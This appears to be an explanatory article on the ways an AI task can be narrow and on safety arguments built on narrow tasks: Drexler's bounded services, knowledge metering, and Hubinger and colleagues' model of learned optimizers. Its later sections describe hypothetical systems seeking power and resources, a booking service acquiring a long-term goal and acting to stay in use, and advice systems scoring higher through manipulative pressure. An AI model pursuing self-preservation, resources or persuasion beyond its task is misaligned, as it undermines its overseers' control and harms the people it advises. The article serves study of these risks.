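# What makes a task narrow: inputs, outputs, objectives and the solutions required

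## Four things about a task that can be narrow

People often divide artificial intelligence (AI) systems into narrow ones, which do one kind of job, and general ones, which can do many. A program that only plays chess is clearly narrow. A translation program is harder to classify. It looks general if judged by its inputs, since it accepts any text, but narrow if judged by its outputs, since it returns only that text in another language. People who disagree about whether it is narrow are disagreeing about what the word means, because a task can be narrow in one respect and broad in another.

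A *model* is the part of an AI system that turns an input into an output. In current systems it is usually a neural network, which amounts to a very long list of numbers (its *weights*) and a recipe for combining them with the input. *Training* sets the weights. An algorithm runs the model on examples, scores the results, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this many times. A *task* is a set of inputs, with a way of judging outputs, that a model is trained on or used for. An *instance* is one case of a task, such as translating a particular sentence when the task is translating English into French.

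### Domains and tasks in machine learning

Machine learning has a standard notation for part of this. Pan and Yang, in *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, needed one because their subject was the reuse of what a model has learned in one setting to do better in another, and to discuss a move between settings they had to write down what a setting is. They split it into two pairs:

- A *domain*, D = {X, P(X)}, is a space X of possible inputs with a probability distribution P(X), that is, how often each input turns up.
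- A *task*, T = {Y, f}, is a space Y of possible outputs, which they call labels, with a function f that gives the right label for each input.

The learner has to infer the function from pairs of inputs and labels. Pan and Yang also write f(x) as P(y|x), the probability of label y given input x, which allows the same input to have different labels.

The running example is a program that decides whether a document belongs to a category. The input records which words occur in the document, and the output is true or false. The domain changes if the documents are in another language, because the possible words are different. It also changes if the language stays the same but the topics shift, because the same words then occur at different rates. The task changes if the program must choose among ten categories instead of two.

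The distribution of the inputs matters as well as their type. Pan and Yang describe programs that work out where a person is inside a building from WiFi signal strengths. A program trained in one month may do worse in another because signal strengths drift over time, even though every reading is still the same type of number from the same type of device. Similarly, a program that could accept any product review but receives only camera reviews has a narrower domain than one that receives reviews of everything.

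The notation separates inputs from outputs, which is enough to describe the disagreement over the translator. It leaves out two other ways a task can be narrow or wide. The first is how much the system may do, and for how long, before it answers. Suppose one program labels a web page by reading it, and another labels it by writing to the page's owner, waiting a week and reading the reply. If the labels agree, X, P(X), Y and f are all the same, so by this notation the two programs perform the same task. The second is how complicated f is. The symbol is the same whether f is a one-line rule or a patchwork of thousands of unrelated rules.

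### The four measures

A task's *input domain* is the range of inputs it can have and how often each occurs. Pan and Yang call this the domain.

*Output format* is the type of thing the system returns, such as a number, a label, a move or a text. A task with a narrow output format can still be hard. Checking whether a proof is correct requires only a yes or no answer, but it may take a mathematician a month.

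*Objective scope* is the extent of a goal in time, resources and permitted effects. Suppose a newspaper has a program that looks at a reader's history and returns one headline to show next. The newspaper could judge each headline by whether the reader opens it, or judge the program by whether the reader still subscribes in five years. The inputs and output format are the same in both versions. But under the five-year goal, headlines that slowly change the reader's habits score better than headlines the reader only likes today, and training will lead the program to choose them. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has argued for building advanced AI as a collection of separate services, was referring to this kind of scope when he spoke of systems that do what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources", in a talk recorded in EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018).

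*Variety of required solutions* is how many different ways of solving a task a system needs in order to cover all its instances. It is the hardest of the four to observe, since nothing in the inputs or outputs shows it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) suggests keeping training tasks "highly restricted", in a sense close to this one, so that training is less likely to produce a model that runs its own internal search for good outputs.

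### Required mappings and required algorithms

"Different ways of solving" hides an ambiguity, and two small tasks bring it out.

Tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) has 5,478 positions that play can reach, or 765 if rotated and mirrored boards count as the same. A player can avoid ever losing by following a few rules, without learning a separate answer for each position. The player completes a line that already holds two of their marks and an empty square, or else blocks the opponent from doing the same. If neither applies, the player looks out for squares that create two threats at once, and otherwise prefers the centre and the corners. Hubinger and colleagues use the game as their example of a task that simple rules solve perfectly, so nothing in training favours a cleverer solution.

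Sorting a list of numbers is in one respect much more varied than a game, though it looks simpler. Three different numbers can arrive in six orders, and each order needs its own rearrangement. Moving the last item to the front sorts 2, 3, 1 but not 3, 1, 2. Ten different numbers can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, and lists have no maximum length, so the number of rearrangements has no limit. Yet one procedure, which a beginner can write in a few lines of code, handles them all. It goes along the list, swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats until a whole pass needs no swap.

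*Required mappings* are the different input-to-output rules that the instances demand. *Required algorithms* are the different procedures a system needs, given that one procedure can produce many mappings. Tic-tac-toe needs few mappings and one short procedure. Sorting needs endlessly many mappings, one for each way of rearranging a list, but only one procedure, so it is correct to call it narrow when counting procedures or varied when counting mappings.

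The number of mappings in a task depends on what counts as a separate rule. Hubinger and colleagues faced this problem when they modelled a training environment as N instances that each need a completely distinct policy, and they concede in a footnote that N is "somewhat vague". It is unclear, for example, whether N is larger for an environment whose broad features stay constant while its details vary at random, or for one with just two families of cases, alike within each family and different between them. They address this by holding every level of detail fixed except one and asking how variety changes on that level. Tasks can sometimes be compared despite the vagueness. Counting a separate rule for every tic-tac-toe position gives 5,478 mappings instead of a handful, but the total is still finite, while the total for sorting is infinite.

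### When one procedure is enough

Computer scientists were asking how many procedures a problem needs long before anyone asked this about neural networks. Rice (1975) gave the question its usual form in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a Purdue University technical report. Given a set of problem instances, a set of algorithms, and a record of how well each algorithm does on each instance, the problem is to choose an algorithm for each instance separately, rather than one for all of them. COSEAL, a network of researchers who work on choosing and tuning algorithms, gives the modern statement on its page *Algorithm Selection*. It defines a set I of instances with a distribution D over it, a set A of algorithms, and a measure m(i, a) of how well algorithm a performs on instance i. The problem is to find a selector s, which assigns an algorithm to each instance, that optimizes the expected value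 of m(i, s(i)) over instances drawn from D.

The selector's gain depends on the problem and can be large. In satisfiability, or SAT, a program must decide whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. In the sequential application track of the 2014 SAT Competition, 35 programs attempted 300 such formulas. The best program solved 77% of them. A perfect selector, which sent each formula to whichever program suited it, would have solved 92%, or about 45 more formulas. All 300 formulas are the same kind of input and call for a yes-or-no answer, yet no single program was best on all of them.

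SAT does not strictly require several algorithms, because a program that tries every assignment in turn would settle all 300 formulas given enough time. That program is just too slow in practice. Similarly, any correct sorting algorithm sorts any list, but some are faster than others on a given list. *Algorithm Selection Using Reinforcement Learning* notes that the fastest algorithm for a computational problem depends on the problem size, input distribution and hardware, and describes training a program to choose among algorithms. Sorting therefore needs one algorithm if only correctness matters and several if speed matters too. The number of algorithms a task requires means little without a stated standard of performance and computing budget.

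A second and worse problem with counting the programs a task needs is that the answer can always be one. A programmer can join a hundred procedures into a single program by adding a few lines that inspect each instance and send it to the right procedure. Rice's selector, bundled with its algorithms, is such a program. Program length is a more reliable measure, and there is an existing theory for it. The joined program is about as long as its hundred parts together, whereas the neighbour-swapping procedure for sorting stays a few lines long however many lists it sorts.

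### How far a new instance departs from old ones

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses that theory. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a definition of intelligence that distinguished ability from practice. He argued that skill at any single task is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks nobody prepared it for.

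In his set-up, an "intelligent system" receives training examples of a task and writes a "skill program", which must then handle new cases without help. With neural networks, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. The possible inputs and responses are fixed from the start, so the differences that interest him lie in the programs rather than in the input domain or output format.

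The tool is *algorithmic complexity*. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string s on some fixed reference computer, and H(s|t) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when it already has t to work from. Programs are strings too, so one can ask how much of one program is still left to write for somebody who holds another. Let Sol be the shortest program that does well enough on the new cases, and TrainSol the shortest that does perfectly on the training cases. Chollet's *generalization difficulty* is then

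GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

If the simplest program that fits the training cases also copes with the new ones, nothing is left to write and GD is zero. If it gives no help at all, GD is close to one. (Chollet's verbal definition describes GD as the share of the solution that the training program explains. The formula gives the share left unexplained, and his own examples follow the formula.)

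In one of those examples, a learner sees two points on a number line, −0.75 with the label False and 0.15 with the label True. The shortest rule that fits is "True if greater than zero", but it mislabels a new point, −0.1, whose label is True. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The shortest rule failed because it discarded the exact positions of the training points, which turned out to matter for the new one.

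Sorting can be made to behave the same way. Someone who has seen only lists of three numbers might settle on three fixed comparisons, which sort any three numbers and leave a fourth untouched. Lists of any length are a new problem for that learner and an old one for a programmer who knows how to sort. To take account of this, Chollet has a second version of GD in which the shortest solution may draw on the system as it stood before training, including whatever its developers built into it. His score for a system then averages over many tasks the quantity

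skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

with a weight for how much one values each task. Priors are the share of the solution that the system started with, and experience is the share that training supplied, counting only information that was both relevant and new to the system. A system scores high by getting far on tasks that depart a long way from what it knew and what it was shown.

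Both of the small tasks above are at the bottom of Chollet's scale. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every continuation does not generalize to new positions in his sense, and a sorting algorithm that someone has proved correct does not generalize to new lists, because the next case involves no uncertainty for the program or its author. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs, after training on many like them, is one step up. A robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee is higher still, and a system that handles entirely new tasks sharing only abstract features with earlier ones is at the top.

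Algorithm selection, as Rice describes it, means choosing which of a set of existing algorithms to use. Chollet adds to this by asking about instances that no existing algorithm can handle.

### Grid puzzles

To test for that, Chollet made a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Every puzzle has the same form. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which some rule has turned the left grid into the right one. It then gets a new left grid and has to produce the right one, including its height and width. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, with ten possible colours. The solver has at most three tries to get the answer exactly right.

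The rule is different in every puzzle. One requires completing a symmetrical pattern, another removing stray cells, and another sliding a red shape until it touches a blue one. Chollet published 400 puzzles for training and 400 for evaluation, and kept another 200 private so that neither a system nor its developers could prepare for them.

Chollet calls each puzzle a task, and a single puzzle is as narrow as tasks get because it has only one rule. If the whole corpus is one task and each puzzle is an instance, every instance requires a new mapping. The vagueness in Hubinger and colleagues' N matters a lot here, because the rating changes from narrow to broad depending on which unit is used. The whole corpus is the sensible unit for a system that has to solve the hidden puzzles.

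It is less clear how many algorithms the corpus requires. A programmer could write a separate procedure for each of the 800 public puzzles, but those procedures would be of little use on the 200 hidden ones. Another option is a procedure that finds the rules. Program synthesis, for instance, searches through small programs for one that turns every left grid in the examples into its right grid, then runs it on the new grid. If such a rule-finder counts as one algorithm, the corpus may need only one. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, concludes that the best systems combine program synthesis with further adaptation during testing. It also reports that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by more than a thousandfold, so the budget matters here as it did for SAT. An unlimited search would presumably find some program that fits three examples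 of almost anything, but that program might not be the rule the puzzle's maker had in mind.

The corpus has also drawn the opposite complaint, that it is not wide at all. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that a system has reached human-level generality, warns that a test built around one class of abstraction puzzle may measure aptitude at that class and not general intelligence. This is plainly right about input domain and output format, since the corpus never presents a sentence or a photograph. To let humans and machines start level, Chollet deliberately left out language and learned symbols and assumed only what he took to be close to innate in people, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The task is therefore wide in the mappings it requires and narrow in nearly everything else. Success on it is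 evidence that a solver can find unfamiliar rules in coloured grids, but the puzzles alone cannot show how far that ability carries to other inputs.

The table rates the three tasks on each measure, with the variety of required solutions split in two. All three have a narrow objective, since each ends when the game is over or the answer is given.

| Task | Input domain | Output format | Objective scope | Required mappings | Required algorithms |
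|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Narrow: 5,478 positions | Narrow: one of nine squares | Narrow: one game, nine moves at most | Few: a handful of rules | One, and short |
| Sorting | Narrow in kind, unlimited in number: lists of any length | Narrow: the same items in order | Narrow: one list | Unlimited: one rearrangement for each order of arrival | One for correctness, several for speed |
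| Grid puzzles | Narrow in kind, very large in number: coloured grids up to 30×30 | Narrow: one grid | Narrow: one puzzle, three tries | Many: a new rule for each puzzle | Perhaps one, if a rule-finding procedure counts; otherwise about one per puzzle |

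## The safety arguments that rely on narrow tasks

Many worries about advanced AI involve systems that come to pursue goals nobody intended, and narrow tasks are one proposed remedy. The idea is that a system with a single limited job would lack either a reason to do serious harm or the means. Researchers have based three arguments on this idea. The first relies on limiting the system's objective, the second on limiting what it learns about the world, and the third on limiting the variety of problems it meets in training. A task can therefore be narrow enough for one argument and far too wide for another.

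### Bounded services

Suppose a company gives an AI system the goal of maximizing the company's share price over twenty years. Almost any plan works better if nobody switches the system off or changes its goal, and if it has more money and computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of final goals lead to the same few intermediate ones: self-preservation, keeping the goal unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He called this *instrumental convergence*, and it is a standard reason for expecting a capable system with a harmless-sounding goal to seek power.

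A longer version of Drexler's EA Global talk appeared in 2019 as a technical report of the same name from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the report, Drexler's reply to Bostrom starts from a condition of Bostrom's own argument, that the agent's final goals concern the future. Many useful tasks don't meet that condition. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and a far more intelligent version would have the same goal. Acquiring more computers would take months longer than the translation and do nothing to improve it.

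Bostrom also holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal, a claim called the *orthogonality thesis*. People usually cite it to warn that a highly intelligent system may have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that it equally allows such a system to have a limited one.

He lists four things a developer can limit: a system's purpose, its scope of action, its resources and its permitted side effects. Software for a self-driving car drives one particular car, usually on particular streets. A future system for cancer research would run experiments in particular laboratories. Objective scope measures these limits, so the argument depends on a narrow objective scope.

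Drexler argues that harder training keeps a system within its limits, because optimizing a design for one purpose squeezes out others. A race car, for example, cannot carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, an efficient translation system will not also plan routes for vehicles, since that ability would take up weights and computation without improving its translations.

The argument has two steps. First, if the score covers only the task, distant effects add nothing to it, so training does not push the system towards them. Second, training pushes the system away from them only if the score also penalizes computation and side effects that people care about. Suppose a translation earns up to 100 points for quality. A system that spends two extra seconds on plans unrelated to the sentence loses nothing unless the developer deducts points for time, say one per second. The developer can deliberately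 set the penalty higher than real prices to shape the system.

Drexler thinks a collection of such services could handle practically everything, including large jobs. Asking users what they want, choosing and configuring systems, checking quality and releasing upgrades are all jobs with a deadline and a budget. So is building a new service, which ends when the new system performs well enough on the available machines.

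Services that give advice are harder to bound, because the output works by changing what a person does. Let p be the probability that a client follows a piece of advice and v the value of the result if they do. If a developer scores advice by its results, the expected score is p × v, which a system can raise by being more persuasive. Suppose the client would follow a plan worth 100 half the time, and a plan worth 80, presented with a lot of pressure, nine times in ten. The first plan scores 50 and the second 72. If the developer instead scores v alone, the value given that the client accepts, the plans score 100 and 80, and pressure doesn't raise the score. Only the objective differs between the two cases, since the inputs and output format are the same.

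Drexler concedes that competition may favour services that are not bounded. The chatbot XiaoIce is a service and each of its replies is short, but its training objectives included forming supportive emotional relationships with users and making conversations last as long as possible. Drexler's argument covers services whose developers choose to bound them, and some developers earn more by not doing so.

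A system can have very wide knowledge and still do a narrow task. Drexler's example is translation, which is a small, well-defined job. Good translation draws on knowledge of almost everything people write about.

### Limits on what a system learns

Four years earlier, Drexler had put more weight on AI systems' ignorance. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) imagines a situation in which AI systems can already improve AI systems rapidly, nobody can read what goes on inside them, commercial pressure ensures that people will use them anyway, and nobody has a full solution to the risks. Drexler asked what a developer could do in the meantime.

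Drexler's first step is to have the improving system produce the smallest system that can still learn well. "MDL" stands for *minimum description length*, the same idea as the shortest program in Chollet's definition of generalization difficulty. Storing facts takes space, and the system is tested on its ability to learn, so making it smaller removes most of the facts. The result is something like an infant, which can learn any language but does not yet know any words. The developer then teaches copies of this learner one specialty each and controls exactly what material each copy sees, which Drexler calls *knowledge metering*. One copy might prove theorems, and another might design hypersonic aircraft without having seen any text about politics.

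Two further measures keep the specialist system narrow after training. The developer can start each job from the same saved state, so nothing learned on one job carries over to the next. The developer can also shrink the system a second time, which can remove its ability to learn altogether.

Withholding information from a system might make it safer, because intelligence alone cannot fill every gap in its knowledge. Someone who has never encountered Chinese could not work out a Chinese dictionary by reasoning, because the words could have been different. The same is true of much of biology and history. A system that has no information about people, and no way to get any, would struggle to manipulate them, whatever its goals.

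The input domain, in training as well as in use, is the relevant measure of a task's narrowness. What the inputs reveal about the world matters much more than how many are possible. A sorting program can receive infinitely many lists without getting any information about the world, whereas a single encyclopedia describes much of it.

Drexler acknowledges that when the training material includes samples of everyday knowledge, the extent of what a system could infer from them "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". The tasks can also reveal information. For instance, a stream of aircraft specifications might suggest a lot about who is ordering the aircraft and why.

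A bigger difficulty is that narrow specialists solve only parts of problems, so people will want to combine them. In Drexler's own example of an engineering system, one component chats and sketches with the user, another turns the conversation into a physical specification, and others propose designs, test them in simulation and store the good ones in a catalogue. Only the component that talks to the user needs everyday language. But the whole system can do things that no component can, and limiting each component's input domain does not limit the system's. Drexler accepts that safe components may add up to a risky system. He also notes that circuit design and strategic planning lie on one continuum, since both work backwards from an end to the means.

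Knowledge limits also cannot be used for jobs that need wide knowledge, and they are of little use for a language model that has learned from a large share of the public web. The 2019 report keeps them as one option and relies mainly on bounded tasks.

### Varied tasks and learned optimizers

Drexler's two arguments concern what a developer asks of a system or shows it, while the remaining argument concerns what kind of procedure training produces. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well by some standard represented inside it. Something can produce good results without being an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in very well, but the person who designed it did the searching.

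Training is itself an optimizer, the *base optimizer*, because it searches through possible weights. The network it finds may also work by searching, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls such a network a *learned optimizer*, or *mesa-optimizer*. The developer writes the base optimizer's objective, but a learned optimizer's objective is whichever one did well in training. A developer who cannot check that objective has some reason to prefer tasks that do not produce learned optimizers.

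To identify those tasks, Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidate policies, so narrowing 1,024 policies to one takes ten bits. They assume that reaching any given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. These can come from training, which adjusts the network in advance, or from the network itself, which can search once it receives an input.

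Their model has four quantities:

- P is the total optimization power of the base optimizer, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- N is the number of instances in the environment, each of which needs a completely distinct policy.
- x is the optimization power that the trained network applies by itself, on each instance, when it runs.
- f(x) is the share of P that training must spend to produce a network capable of x.

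Whatever remains after paying f(x) goes into tuning the network's behaviour directly. That remainder, P − f(x), has to serve N instances that have nothing in common, so each gets one Nth of it. The network's own search is different. It happens after the instance is known, so all of it goes to that instance. The total on each instance is therefore

(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this largest, with the condition that f(x) cannot exceed P.

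As an invented example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x², so each extra unit of search uses more of P than the one before. Raising x slightly adds 1 to the total per unit of x and subtracts 2x/N per unit. These effects balance at x = N/2. The search cannot go past x = 100, because f(100) uses all of P.

| Instances N | Search x | Direct tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total if x were 0 |
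|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With two instances, search is hardly worth having. With 100, it adds a quarter to the total. At 200, all the training effort goes into producing a good searcher and none into direct tuning, so more instances can't shift the balance further. In general, with N instances, training adds search until one more unit of it takes N units of training effort, because a unit of search helps on every instance while a unit of tuning is split N ways.

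The formula x = N/2 does not include P, so if P rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and N stays at 100, x is still 50 and all the additional effort goes into tuning. In this model, a developer who keeps N small therefore also keeps learned search weak, however much computing power goes into training. This is a strong form of the case for narrow tasks, and it is why Hubinger and colleagues mention Drexler's services as a possible way to get general capabilities from restricted training.

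But the result depends on f, and nobody knows its shape for a real network. Suppose that search requires 2,500 units before it does any good, so that f(x) = 2,500 + x². Then learned search is not worthwhile below 100 instances, and training produces none. At 150 instances it produces x = 75. A developer who added variety gradually would see no change at first and then a sudden one. Some such threshold is plausible, since the authors themselves observe that training improves a network through small steps, and that much of a search procedure may have to be in place before it improves the score.

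A more damaging possibility is that f grows with N. Hubinger and colleagues assume that it does not, or not much, because search is a general procedure that looks similar everywhere. They grant in a footnote that it "won't be completely independent". Readers of the paper objected more strongly that efficient search depends on knowledge of the particular problem. For example, SAT formulas whose clauses contain at most two variables can be solved by a special fast method, but a program that does not contain that method cannot benefit from it. If a network must acquire such knowledge for every kind of instance, f grows with the variety of instances. If f(x) = Nx²/100, for example, the N cancels and the best x is 50 whether there are two instances or 200, so variety no longer affects how much search training produces.

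This toy model makes many questionable assumptions, as its authors acknowledge, and which version of f is right is an empirical question. Researchers have since tested how task variety affects small networks that learn linear regression. Search also generalizes well only if the network can tell which options it has, predict where each leads and judge the outcome. The first two are easy in chess because of its rules, but in most practical tasks they are not.

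### Which instances to count

Developers are supposed to keep N low, but Hubinger and colleagues concede that N is vague, and different ways of counting it can reverse the model's prediction. Suppose a developer trains a delivery robot in 200 office buildings, each with different furniture and one of two floor plans. Counting buildings gives N = 200, and the model predicts that training puts everything into search, while counting floor plans gives N = 2 and a prediction of almost no search.

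Their suggestion to hold every level of detail fixed except one answers some questions. For example, adding a third and a fourth floor plan, with the furniture as varied as before, should increase the pull towards search. But the suggestion gives no threshold, so the developer cannot use it to judge whether 200 buildings were too many to begin with.

Distinguishing the mappings a task requires from the algorithms it requires removes part of the confusion. N cannot count mappings, because the model would then predict powerful learned search for sorting. But training that improves the one neighbour-swapping procedure improves it for all lists at once, so training does not have to be split between the different orders.

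N cannot quite be a count of algorithms either, because a single algorithm, searching ahead through possible moves, plays every chess position. Chess would then have N = 1, though it is one of the games that Hubinger and colleagues offer as a reason to expect search. N fits their argument if it is the number of different procedures a task would need if none of them were a search. That number is low for tic-tac-toe and sorting, but no one knows it for most real tasks.

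### One long maze

Even a reliable count of N would not rule out learned optimizers, because Hubinger and colleagues describe a second way they can arise that does not require variety in the task. Training tends to produce simple solutions, partly because developers often penalise large weights, though neural networks seem to lean towards simple functions even without a penalty. A search procedure can be a very short description of very complicated behaviour, because it specifies how to find the right actions without listing them.

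Their example is a single maze. The task is to take the maze as input and return a path from start to finish, and training never presents any other maze. One solution is to store a list of the turns. If the maze has 20,000 left-or-right junctions and the turns follow no pattern, the list takes about 20,000 bits. A program that tries passages and backs out of dead ends might take a few thousand bits, and its length stays the same however large the maze is. Strong enough pressure towards short descriptions would then favour the program, which solves every maze.

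The formula gives the opposite answer for this case. With N = 1 and the same P and f as in the table, x is one half, and training puts practically all its effort into direct tuning. The maze is also narrow by every measure of a task, with one input, one format, an objective that ends with the path, and a single required mapping. In Chollet's terms, the generalization difficulty of all other mazes is zero, because the shortest program that solves the training maze also solves them. He treats that as an easy case for a learner, but it is a failure for someone who hoped that a narrow task would produce a narrow system.

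How much this matters depends on how strongly real training favours short descriptions, and on what else it favours. A stored list of turns is quick to read out, whereas search takes time, so Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on length to encourage learned optimizers and a penalty on running time to discourage them. Drexler's 2019 report lists limits on a model's size and on the computation it uses to run as pressures that remove unwanted abilities. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, these limits have opposite effects on search, and a developer who follows Drexler should penalize running time and be wary of penalizing size. The 2015 proposal deliberately penalizes size as heavily as possible to get a general learner, so its safety depends on the knowledge that the developer withholds.

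Another of their points also conflicts with Drexler's view that world knowledge can be unlimited. People often act as optimizers, so a network that predicts people well may need some machinery for reasoning about optimization, which it could then use itself. This can happen even when the task is not about people, because people produced most of the data. A translator that learns from everything people have written has a bounded objective, but it has a great deal of human behaviour to model. The authors present this as a possibility but do not estimate how likely it is.

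### A learned goal without the task's limits

Learned optimizers matter to the bounded-service argument because training one on a bounded objective does not guarantee that its goal will be bounded. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network rewarded for reaching a door in training mazes where every door is red. A network that seeks doors earns the same reward as one that seeks red things. The two behave differently only after training, when the doors are blue and something else is red.

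Training can fail to teach limits on time and resources in the same way. Suppose a flight-booking service is trained with each booking scored separately on price and convenience. It could learn the goal of finding a customer a cheap flight today, or of finding that customer cheap flights over the coming years. If no booking in training affects a later one, both goals lead to the same bookings and the same scores. After release, the service might be able to keep notes or bargain with airlines. The long-term goal then gives it a reason to do things that the short-term goal does not, including making sure that it stays in use.

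Drexler's answer is that planning years ahead takes computation, so training that penalizes computation should remove it. This works against a network that makes long plans during training. It is less effective against a network that has a long-term goal but, because nothing carries over between bookings, makes no long plans until they would be useful. Such a goal might require almost no extra computation during training.

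The limits most likely to hold are those that do not depend on what the network has learned to pursue. In the 2019 report, Drexler describes several: controlling what information reaches a system, keeping its working memory separate from its long-term learning, and restricting the resources it can use. A flight-booking service that starts each job from the same saved state, with no notes and access only to a list of fares, cannot act on a plan for next year even if its goal extends that far. Adding limits on memory, time and access to a service bounded only by its scoring makes it much less open to the objection, although it may also make the service less useful.

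The objection establishes only a possibility. A service that does not search internally has no learned goal in this sense, and Hubinger and colleagues said in 2019 that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous learned optimizers. They also said the conditions that would produce them were very poorly understood. Their main example is human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. They warn against relying too heavily on this analogy.

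Language models changed the debate in a way that neither side had planned for. When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, he thought that its general model of AI development had held up well, but that the technology had developed very differently from what he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, whereas a single general model now provides many services, with further training and written instructions to fit it to each. He thought this weakened, but did not refute, his case that one general agent would be needlessly complicated to build. He also did not find the models reassuring, because a system that can imitate all sorts of people can, given the wrong prompt, play one who plans to conquer the world.

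For these models, much of what bounds a service is instructions added after the main training, which a user or developer can change in a minute. Drexler judged the resulting focus on the task flawed but real. He also thought that people would probably build general agents even though services could do most of the same work. The commercial reason is that an owner who wants as much money as possible, with as little supervision as possible, has an open-ended goal, and a set of bounded services does not meet it unless somebody directs them. The 2019 report had already identified autonomous corporations that maximize profit without limits as an enormous risk.

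### Misuse of a narrow model

In the same reassessment, Drexler expected the main threat to come from people, whether through irresponsibility, a desire for power or malice. Narrow objectives don't protect against this threat, because a tool that does only what its user asks, within its limits, and then stops is what a user with bad intentions would want.

Models of biological sequences show this most clearly. They learn from DNA or proteins, so their inputs are long strings in a small alphabet. Their training data contains no politics or everyday language, which brings them close to the specialist that Drexler described in 2015. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, describes one that learned from genomic data, can predict the effects of genetic variation and supports design at the scale of whole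 genomes. The brief predicts that such tools will speed up beneficial research and says they could also reshape biosecurity.

In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) treats the genomic model Evo 2 as a sign of where the field is going and warns that similar future tools could help people develop new or more harmful pathogens. Harvard's Belfer Center expects the nearest risk to come from general language models and other open tools that make expert knowledge easier to obtain. It rates AI-assisted pathogen design, partly using genome language models, as the pathway with the gravest long-term consequences.

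These are forecasts about later tools, and evidence about the present ones is limited, but they still count against the assumption that narrow systems are safe. The Belfer Center also traces the risk to a combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing, each useful by itself. Drexler raised this difficulty about joining safe components in 2015. None of the four measures of a task would identify the problem in advance. A DNA sequence and a record of chess moves are both strings of symbols in a fixed format, but the DNA sequence can be dangerous because of what somebody can do with it afterwards.

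*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that some developers have responded by removing the sequences of dangerous pathogens from the training data, so that a model performs worse on hazardous tasks but remains useful for legitimate ones. This is knowledge metering applied to one part of a subject. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, points out that this approach has limits. Here the developer also has to withhold knowledge that is very close to what the model is for.

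## Linear regression learned from examples

Hubinger and colleagues argued that varied training favours general procedures, but they had no experiment to show how much variety is needed. That question is hard to answer with language models, because nobody knows how to divide a large share of the web into tasks and count them. Researchers have instead used a much smaller problem, linear regression, in which they can set the number of tasks exactly.

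*Linear regression* predicts a number by multiplying each input by a fixed slope and adding up the results. For example, an estate agent who values flats at 5,000 per square metre, less 1,000 for each year of age, is using a rule with two slopes. The learner has to work out the slopes from examples.

### The experiment

A *transformer*, the type of neural network behind current language models, reads a sequence and predicts what comes next. It can often learn a new task from a few examples in the sequence, with no change to its weights, an ability called *in-context learning*. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues studied this ability by training transformers on sequences of regression examples.

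Each sequence had one hidden rule with eight slopes. The network read eight random input numbers and predicted the output. It then read the true output and the next eight inputs, predicted again, and so on for 16 examples. Random noise with a variance of 0.25 typically shifted each output by about half a unit. Training lowered the loss, which was the squared error averaged over all 16 predictions.

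Before training, the researchers drew M rules at random. Each training sequence used one of these rules, with fresh inputs and noise. After training, they tested the network on the same rules and on new ones from the same source. They varied M up to about a million while keeping the kind of input, the output format and the loss the same.

### Two ways to predict the next point

A network that has trained on M rules could remember them all. Given some examples, it would check how well each remembered rule fits and take an average, with more weight on the rules that fit better:

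estimated rule = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here wᵢ is the i-th remembered rule, Eᵢ is its total squared error on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The weights pᵢ add up to one.

The alternative is *ridge regression*, which remembers no rules. It calculates the slopes that fit the examples best, with a slight pull towards zero:

estimated rule = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

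X is a table of the inputs with one example per row, y is the list of outputs, and I is the identity matrix. With only one input, the formula becomes the sum of x × y, divided by the total of σ² and the sum of x².

The weighted average is the best possible method if the M remembered rules are the only ones that exist. Ridge regression is the best if a slope can be any number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of one. Raventós and colleagues drew their M rules from that same bell curve, so no method can beat the weighted average on the training rules or ridge regression on new ones.

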